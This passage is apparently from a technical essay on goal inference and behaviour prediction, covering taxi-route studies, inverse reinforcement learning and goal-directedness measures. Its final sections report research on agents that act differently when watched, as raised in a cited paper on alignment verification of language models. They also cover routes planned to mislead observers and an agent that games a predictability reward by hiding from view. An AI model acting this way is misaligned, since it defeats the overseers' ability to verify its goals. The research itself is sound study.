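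Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, compared counts with goal inference. They recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers, used 80% of the routes for training, and predicted 55,725 turns on the rest. They excluded intersections where the driver had only one option.

Their planner gives each stretch of road a cost based on features such as its type, speed and turns. It learns the costs from the drivers' routes, using the maximum-entropy model of noise. To predict a turn, it adds up the probabilities of all routes to the destination that begin with that turn.

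| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 46.4% | 1.13 bits |
| Best count by destination | 85.8% | 0.46 bits |
| Best count by recent road segments | 86.2% | 0.46 bits |
| Planner | 91.0% | 0.35 bits |
| Planner with time of day and traffic reports | 93.2% | 0.29 bits |

The counts used no traffic reports, so the fair comparison is between the best count and the planner without them. The planner made about a third fewer errors. But Ziebart and colleagues gave it each driver's actual destination, so the result measures only how well it predicts actions when the goal is known.

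Counting turns by destination used the same information but didn't make predictions more accurate. The researchers divided the map into cells and kept a separate count of turns for drivers heading to each cell. Accuracy was highest when a single cell covered the whole map, which amounts to ignoring the destination. With four million cells, accuracy fell to 59.3% because there were hardly any earlier trips to match.

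Krumm reported a higher accuracy for counts, about 90%, but according to Ziebart and colleagues, 28% of the decisions in that test had only one option. If the model got all of those right, its accuracy on the rest was about 86%, almost the same as that of the best count-based model for the taxis.

The planner also did better when the observer had to infer the destination. After the first fifth of a trip, its guess was 5.8 km from the true destination on average, compared with 8.5 km for the best count-based model. After nine tenths, the errors were 3.3 km and 6.4 km. The planner's prior was based on past destinations, as in goal inference on the simulated pedestrians, and here it depended on where the trip began.

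### Moving a wall in the crossing

The taxi test used the same road network for training and testing. Goal inference should have a larger advantage when the layout changes. Suppose somebody blocks the first cell of the crossing's north arm and opens a detour to the north end, marked d, from the middle of the east arm:

```
# # # N d d #
# # # o # d #
# # # # # d #
W o o C o o E
# # # o # # #
# # # o # # #
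# # # S # # #
```

All agents enter from the south, know about the change, and are equally likely to want any of the other three ends. Before the change, the observer watched 3,000 agents, a third going to each end, and counted their moves from each cell, grouped by the previous move. At the centre, these counts still give the closed north exit a probability of one third. A planner with the new map predicts that agents that want the north end will go east, as will those that want the east end, so it gives east a probability of two thirds.

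| Observer at the centre | North | East | West | Top-1 accuracy | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old counts | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33.3% | 1.585 bits |
| Old counts with the closed exit ruled out | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% | 1 bit |
| Planner | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 66.7% | 0.918 bits |

(The accuracies assume that the observer breaks ties at random.)

Most of the difference in log loss disappears if the observer notices the wall and rules out the move it blocks, which requires no theory of goals. Knowing where the diverted agents will go instead reduces the loss by only another 0.08 bits.

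Predictions from the counts are far worse later in the journey. From the middle of the east arm, 1,000 recorded agents walked on to the east end and none turned north, where there used to be a wall. With α = 1, a turn into the detour gets a probability of 1/1,004, and the observer loses nearly 10 bits when an agent makes it. The four new cells have no counts, so the observer loses another 2 bits on each move there.

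For an agent going to the north end, the counts lose about 19.6 bits between the centre and the goal. The planner loses 1.585 bits, exactly the uncertainty about which of three goals the agent has. For agents going east or west, the two methods lose almost the same total. Nearly all the extra loss from moving the wall is therefore on the north route, and an observer who checked only average accuracy at the centre would miss most of it.

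The counts recover slowly because they still include all the old data. It would take 17,000 more journeys to bring the probability of the closed exit below 5%. An observer who discarded the table and started again would, on average, have a lower log loss at the centre after three journeys.

The planner succeeds only because it has the new map. With the old one, it would predict the same blocked move as the count-based method. Even with the new map, it would be wrong if the agents didn't know about the detour, and the observer would then have to track their beliefs.

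### Counting goals instead of moves

Some counts remain useful after the map changes. Suppose the observer has watched one agent finish at the north end on eight days out of ten, and at each of the other ends once. Counting its moves at the centre gives a probability of about 80% for a step north, which is useless on the new map. Counting its destinations also gives about 80% for the north end, and this estimate is as informative as before. Combined with the new map, it gives a probability of about 90% for a step east.

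*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) also describes an observer that counts goals and plans moves. In its model, each agent has preference probabilities, θ, and an efficiency, β. On each trial, the agent draws a goal from θ and moves toward it, more or less directly depending on β. When the observer can see where each trial ends, learning θ is much like keeping a smoothed count of destinations. When a trial stops early, the observer can still divide that trial's count among the goals that fit the path.

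An observer can also learn what agents try to avoid along the way. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) describes a predictor that learns how strongly people avoid features of their surroundings, such as obstacles, instead of which particular spots they prefer. If somebody moves an obstacle, the predictor applies the same avoidance at the new location, so it can be used in a rearranged room or a different building.

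### How much each method has to learn

A table for an 11×11 grid with five actions has 121 rows with four independent probabilities each, or 484 numbers. With ten possible goals, an observer who already has a planner needs only nine numbers for the prior. Keeping a separate table for each goal would mean learning 4,840 numbers, and the taxi counts by destination failed because they too had so many numbers to learn.

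The comparison favors the planner because it leaves out the map, the list of goals and the model of how agents choose, which somebody has to supply in advance. Estimating even nine numbers can take a lot of data if the observer wants to learn each agent's habits, as the ten walks to 24 places showed.

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) measured this trade-off in simulated driving. A robot car in the middle lane had one truck ahead of it in its own lane and another in the right lane. It did best if it merged left in front of a car whose "human" driver was also a program. One version of the robot assumed that the driver was pursuing a goal and learned how much the driver cared about five things, such as making progress and avoiding a collision. Another used a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly.

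When the goal-based model matched the simulated driver exactly, it needed the least data. The network didn't improve even with a lot of recorded driving, because the recordings didn't cover the situations that the robot's manoeuvres created. It did improve when the researchers added examples of the driver responding to an ideal robot, but such examples would be hard to obtain in practice.

Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver so that the goal-based model was wrong. The robot still drove fairly well with it, and the model transferred better to a new situation. This was partly luck, because the wrong predictions happened to lead to good plans over the robot's short planning horizon. They were no more accurate than the network's. The study scored the robot's driving, so it is only indirect evidence about prediction.

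### When counts win

People often keep to a familiar route when a better one opens. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of virtual mazes in which most participants, after repeating a route nine times, missed half of the shortcuts that opened. A planning model given their goal would confidently predict the shortcut. If it gave the shortcut a 90% chance and agents took it half the time, its log loss would be 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50% prediction.

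Human observers make the same mistake. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people an agent taking the shortest route from work to home either two or eight times, and then opened a shortcut. After two repetitions, 94% of the observers expected the agent to take the shortcut, compared with 86% after eight. The observers allowed somewhat for habit, but probably too little.

When a wall blocks the route, however, someone who habitually turns north at the centre of the crossing has to do something else, so their habit no longer makes the old counts useful for predicting what they will do.

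Counts and other learned patterns also do well when the layout stays fixed and there is plenty of data. Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to recognise which of five destinations an agent was heading for on 64×64 grid maps. The networks identified the goal earlier and more accurately than inverse planning based on route costs. Three of the four networks were trained and tested on a single map, with destinations from training, so their tests included no moved walls or new goals.

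A planner can also be less accurate than simple frequencies because its model doesn't suit the world. In *Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques*, Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru (2020) compared a method based on landmarks, conditions that every plan for a goal has to meet, with two learned classifiers. One classifier treats the observed actions as an unordered set, and the other is a neural network that processes them in order. The table shows accuracy after 70% of the agent's actions. In the worlds with two goals, agents pursued the more common one about 80% of the time.

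| World | Landmarks | Landmarks with goal frequencies | Set-based classifier | Sequence network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with keys, 2 goals | 1% | 77% | 96% | 98% |
| Grid with keys, 10 goals | 0% | 0% | 59% | 21% |
| Parcel delivery, 10 goals | 69% | 69% | 47% | 49% |
| Bank customers, 2 goals | Could not run | Could not run | 100% | 80% |

The grid has no useful landmarks because an agent can usually reach a goal in many ways, so the landmark method failed almost completely. Adding goal frequencies raised its score to 77%, about what an observer would get by always naming the more common goal. This poor result applies to one kind of planner, not to goal inference in general. Borrajo and colleagues note that comparing the costs of optimal plans could work in the grid, though it can take too much computation.

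Every bank customer who was going to buy a house first opened a savings account, and no other customer did. The researchers had added this step, which did nothing to bring the purchase closer. A planner has no basis for treating it as evidence, but the set-based classifier used it to identify the goal every time, even after a tenth of the actions. Real agents give similar clues. Somebody who puts on a coat before walking down the corridor is probably leaving the building, even though putting it on doesn't bring them closer to the lifts.

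But on parcel delivery, the landmark method did better than the learned methods. Agents could move ten packages in many different orders, so the same sequence rarely appeared twice in the learned methods' training data, even with 10,000 examples. The landmark method didn't rely on repeated sequences, because loading a package onto the right plane is a step toward the same goal whatever the agent did before.

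## When behaviour cannot settle the goal

In those tests, the researchers knew each agent's goal and could check the predictions against it. Someone watching an unfamiliar agent doesn't know its goal. Watching for longer may not help, because agents with different goals can behave in exactly the same way.

Suppose an agent always walks to the east end of the crossing, where there is a coffee machine and a phone charger. It may want coffee or a charged phone. The best move in every cell is the same for both goals, so after a thousand journeys the observer can predict every step, but the probabilities of the two goals haven't changed. Then somebody moves the charger to the west end, and the agent comes in from the south. An observer who thought the two goals equally likely loses 1 bit at the centre. One who had given coffee a probability of 0.99 predicted every earlier step correctly, but loses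 6.64 bits if the agent turns west.

The maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied is a real case. In training, going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner were nearly the same, and the difference showed only when the researchers put the cheese elsewhere.

### How much behaviour reveals about rewards

Recovering a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a large set of reward functions usually makes the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this gives no evidence that the chosen function is the right one.

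A noisy agent reveals more than a perfect one, because it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Even so, some ambiguity remains. Under the maximum-entropy model of noise, with discount factor γ and actions that have certain outcomes,

r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ V(s′)

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The observer can estimate π by watching, but can't see V, the value the agent places on being in each state. Whatever numbers the observer puts in for V, the formula gives a reward function that would produce exactly the observed policy. Changing V in this way is called *potential shaping*. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a given starting point and given transition rules, the only other ambiguity concerns rewards for things the agent never does.

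Potential shaping is harmless on a fixed map, but it can change the agent's behaviour when the map changes. Suppose γ = 1 and we lower V at the centre of the crossing by 10. The agent now gains an extra 10 for stepping into the centre and loses 10 for stepping out, which cancel on every journey. If the centre is then locked, an agent that tries to step in stays where it is. If the reward is for the attempt, the agent gains 10 every time it tries and may never stop, though the original reward gave it no reason to try. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that reward functions an observer can't tell apart under the old rules can differ by any amount where the rules change.

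One remedy is to observe the agent in more than one environment, each with different transition rules. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an exact condition under which two such environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. The condition assumes that the observer knows the agent's policies perfectly, which never happens in practice. In one of the paper's examples, a reward function that almost explains the behaviour in both environments still leads to poor behaviour in a third.

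Another remedy is to assume something about the rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a condition, due to van der Laan and colleagues, that determines them exactly: some known way of behaving has an expected reward of zero in every state. If standing still is worth nothing, for example, the formula above gives

V(s) = −α ln π(stay | s) / (1 − γ)

The observer can then calculate V from how often the agent stands still in each cell, and calculate the rewards from V. But the agent's behaviour can't confirm the assumption, which would be false if, for example, the agent were tired and liked standing still.

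### A different goal or a different kind of irrationality

So far the observer has at least known how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a reward function R into a policy π, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that

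p(R) = π

If the observer knows nothing about the agent's planner, no behaviour rules out any reward function, because the planner could be one that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it is given.

For an agent that always fetches coffee, all of these explanations fit:

| How the agent chooses | What it wants |
| --- | --- |
| It takes the best route to what it wants | Coffee |
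| It always does the worst thing for itself | To avoid coffee |
| It follows a fixed routine and ignores rewards | Nothing |
| It takes whatever pays most at this moment | To make exactly the moves it makes |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The second explanation reverses both parts of the first, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the last two need little more than a description of it, so they are among the simplest possible.

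These results hold for what the researchers call reasonable programming languages, since somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest code. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, because human biases involve so much detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect what people will pay for things, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such effect.

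This ambiguity doesn't prevent prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and so can already predict every action. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post, one of them points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and someone who only wants predictions can use either. But the ambiguity matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the agent. If the agent wants coffee, a helper should bring some, but if it wants to avoid coffee and keeps failing, a helper should take the coffee machine away.

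Real observers have seen only part of the agent's policy, so some explanations are more useful to them than others. "It follows a fixed routine" gives them no prediction for a cell the agent has never visited. "It wants coffee and plans well" does, and "it wants to avoid coffee and always picks the worst action for that goal" gives the same prediction. Explaining behaviour by goals can therefore be useful even if more than one goal fits.

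People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible, which observation alone can't supply. One such assumption in the softmax formula used in inverse planning is that β is positive. Observation alone can't establish this, because reversing the signs of both β and the action values would leave every probability unchanged.

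Such assumptions can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume people discount later rewards at a constant rate and don't mind risk, despite much evidence against both. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a mistaken model of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred rewards, though the errors shrank as the model improved. An agent's false beliefs are another source of error. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that differences between an agent's internal model and the world strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

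### Whether the goal is in the agent

It might be that there is no hidden fact to find. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. They turn this into a score. Given a possible goal, find the β for which the noisily rational policy π_β best predicts the agent, and compare its forecasts with guessing among the K available actions:

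score = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂(1/K)]

The sum of the scores over several decisions is how much lower an observer's log loss is when predicting from the goal than when guessing at random.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, one that always does scores the maximum of 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. They mention that a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance would fix this, but they leave it out for simplicity.

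In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can be objective, because it measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Some of their objections are technical. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting it, so wandering looks the same as searching. Likewise, if there is a black hole instead of cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, every route is equally good for reaching it.

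These cases are only a minor problem for the measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The black-hole mouse also scores zero if the model gives both routes the same outcome, because the goal then predicts the mouse's route no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this result depends on how somebody sets up the model, which is true but applies to any measurement of this kind.

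The objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any piece. It may want to eat now, or it may be willing to come even if it had to wait until tomorrow. An experimenter can settle any one of these questions by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, but there is always another. The coffee and the charger raise the same problem, because both goals get the same score while the two are in the same place.

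When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the best score over a class of reward functions, and somebody has to choose the class. If it includes a reward for making exactly the moves the agent makes, every agent with a fixed routine gets the maximum score.

For a forecaster, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. If attributing goals is only a way of predicting, it doesn't matter much that the goal depends partly on the description, as long as the predictions are good. Anyone who wants to know what the agent would do in a situation nobody has tried needs more than a good score on past behaviour. (Rajcic and Søgaard think that probes have a similar problem, because somebody has to choose the examples of goal-directed systems that train them.)

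Another difficulty is that most methods assume a single agent whose surroundings don't react to it. If two mice compete for a piece of cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell.

### Agents that are still learning

Someone new to a film service may watch a bit of everything before discovering that they like thrillers best, so their early choices are poor evidence of their tastes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worked out what an observer can infer in such cases. In their setting, the agent receives a reward after each action and learns from it, while the observer sees only the actions.

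A *no-regret learner* is an agent whose average shortfall compared with always acting optimally shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes the learner's latest action is its favourite does almost as well as the learner. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the learner's. With several states, the observer remembers the latest action in each, and the extra shortfall is at most the number of states.

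Whatever method an observer uses to estimate an agent's rewards, there is a no-regret learner for which the average error never shrinks to zero, however long the observer watches. For example, someone who has settled on the canteen for lunch no longer shows whether they think the sandwich shop is awful or nearly as good.

The other kind of learner gradually finds out the true rewards but always chooses noisily, by the softmax formula. An observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards can recover each reward by counting choices. Suppose β is 1 and somebody ends up going to the canteen 60% of the time, the sandwich shop 30% and the noodle bar 10%. The canteen's reward is then ln 2, or 0.69, higher than the sandwich shop's, which is ln 3, or 1.10, higher than the noodle bar's. The observer needs the sum because adding the same amount to all three rewards wouldn't change the choices.

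An agent that never stops making mistakes can reveal more about its preferences than one that learns to act perfectly. The results behind this claim are theorems rather than experimental findings, and they cover agents whose true preferences stay the same while they learn. Some of the guarantees that Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope for with noisy learners are still conjectures, such as a bound on the gap between the observer's forecast of the agent's choices and the agent's eventual policy.

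### Agents that hide their goals

An agent that knows it is being watched can act differently. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that proofs that behaviour can identify a goal usually assume that the agent's policy doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data. If the agent can tell when it is being tested, a limited number of tests may not be enough to identify its goal. For example, if an agent goes to the north end of a crossing when there is a camera and to the east end when there isn't, it will seem perfectly predictable because the recordings will only show it going north.

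An agent can also mislead an observer who sees everything it does. In the noisy version of the crossing, suppose an agent comes from the south and wants to reach the north end. At the centre it steps east, comes back, and then goes north. The step east raises the observer's probability for the east goal to 0.895, so the observer gives the step back only a 14% chance and loses 2.8 bits on it. The turn north adds another 1.6 bits. By making two extra moves, the agent adds about 4.4 bits to the observer's loss. This works only if the observer doesn't know that the agent always takes a false step first, since an observer who knew would expect the step back.

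Savas and colleagues designed agents to do this systematically. Their planner calculates what an observer would conclude at each point on the map. This is practical because, in their model, the observer's conclusion depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. The planner then chooses a route that makes some other goal look more likely than the true one for as much of the journey as possible.

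In the first study, 320 people each saw part of one route through a 9×9 grid with two possible goals and guessed which goal the agent was heading for. People were wrong ten times as often with the deceptive routes as with the shortest route. A simple strategy, going to the false goal first and then to the true one, also worked well on this map.

In a second study, with 240 people and four possible goals, planning the deception had an advantage. The simple trick was much less effective than before. A method that improves the shortest route bit by bit led people to a wrong first guess about as often as the planned routes did, but many of those people named the true goal as their second guess. A second guess helped very little with the planned routes.

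This is good evidence that people expect agents to take efficient routes and that an agent can exploit that expectation. It doesn't show how long the deception would last, because each person judged only one route and had no chance to learn the agent's habits.

Deception also takes time. On a map of Manhattan with real traffic speeds, Savas and colleagues required the agent to have an 80% chance of arriving within a set time. Given 30 minutes, the agent had no time for a detour and took a shortest route, but given 40, it first headed across town towards a false goal. It also stopped deceiving when it believed the observer expected it to move almost at random. Such an observer can infer little from the route, whether or not the agent tries to mislead it.

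Strouse and colleagues tested an observer that had time to learn. They first trained an agent, Alice, to reveal or hide which of two corners she was heading for. They then fixed her policy and trained a second agent, Bob, who had to reach the same corner by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer when Alice hid her goal than when she revealed it, and Alice got there first more often, by a similar margin.

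Alice lost nothing by hiding her goal here, because she could delay the move that revealed it without lengthening her route. The estimate of Bob's loss is fairly conservative, because he had trained with that particular Alice and the researchers reported the best of ten Bobs for each Alice.

In their second game, Alice had to take a longer route to hide her goal. Each corner had a door, and she could pick up the key to the right door, which revealed her goal, or go farther for a master key that opened both. Bob started closer to the doors. When Alice took the shortest route, he beat or tied with her nearly every time. When the researchers trained her to hide her goal, she learned to go for the master key in about half of the training runs. Bob beat or tied with these versions of her much less than half the time.

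### Agents that want to be understood

A robot working beside people has the opposite aim, which is to be understood. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) planned routes for an agent with this aim in gridworlds where the observer can see only a few of the cells. The observer is a program that uses inverse planning, and the agent knows exactly how the observer reasons and what it has seen.

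In one grid with three possible goals, the observer could see only one row of cells. An agent heading for the left-hand goal avoided crossing that row straight ahead, which would have made the middle goal look more likely. Instead, it went to the left-most visible cell and stepped back into view there before carrying on. In another grid, where the observer noticed the agent only half the time, the agent chose a longer route with more visible cells.

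The table compares these routes with the shortest ones. For goals, the error is the distance between the observer's probabilities and the truth, added up over the journey. For actions and cells, it is roughly the number of wrong guesses. (The route lengths are approximate, calculated from the penalties for moving.)

| What the agent tried to make clear | Error, shortest route | Error, helpful route | Moves, shortest route | Moves, helpful route |
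| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its goal (left) | 4.0 | 3.4 | 14 | 16 |
| Its goal (middle) | 3.5 | 2.9 | 12 | 20 |
| Its next action | 3.3 | 1.5 | 14 | 14 |
| Its next cell | 8.4 | 2.5 | 14 | 18 |

Making the goal clear helped only modestly and could make the journey much longer. Making the next action predictable more than halved the errors without adding moves, because the agent could choose among routes of the same length. The two tasks used different grids, so the gains are not directly comparable. The agent had also planned for exactly the observer it was tested with, and a person might find an agent that keeps stepping back into view more puzzling than helpful.

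Lepers and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent only for having predictable actions, with no penalty for long routes. The agent walked to a part of the maze where the observer couldn't see it and kept trying to move down. The observer thought the agent was somewhere else, close to its goal, and predicted "down" correctly every time. The agent reached its goal only after the researchers put the penalty back.
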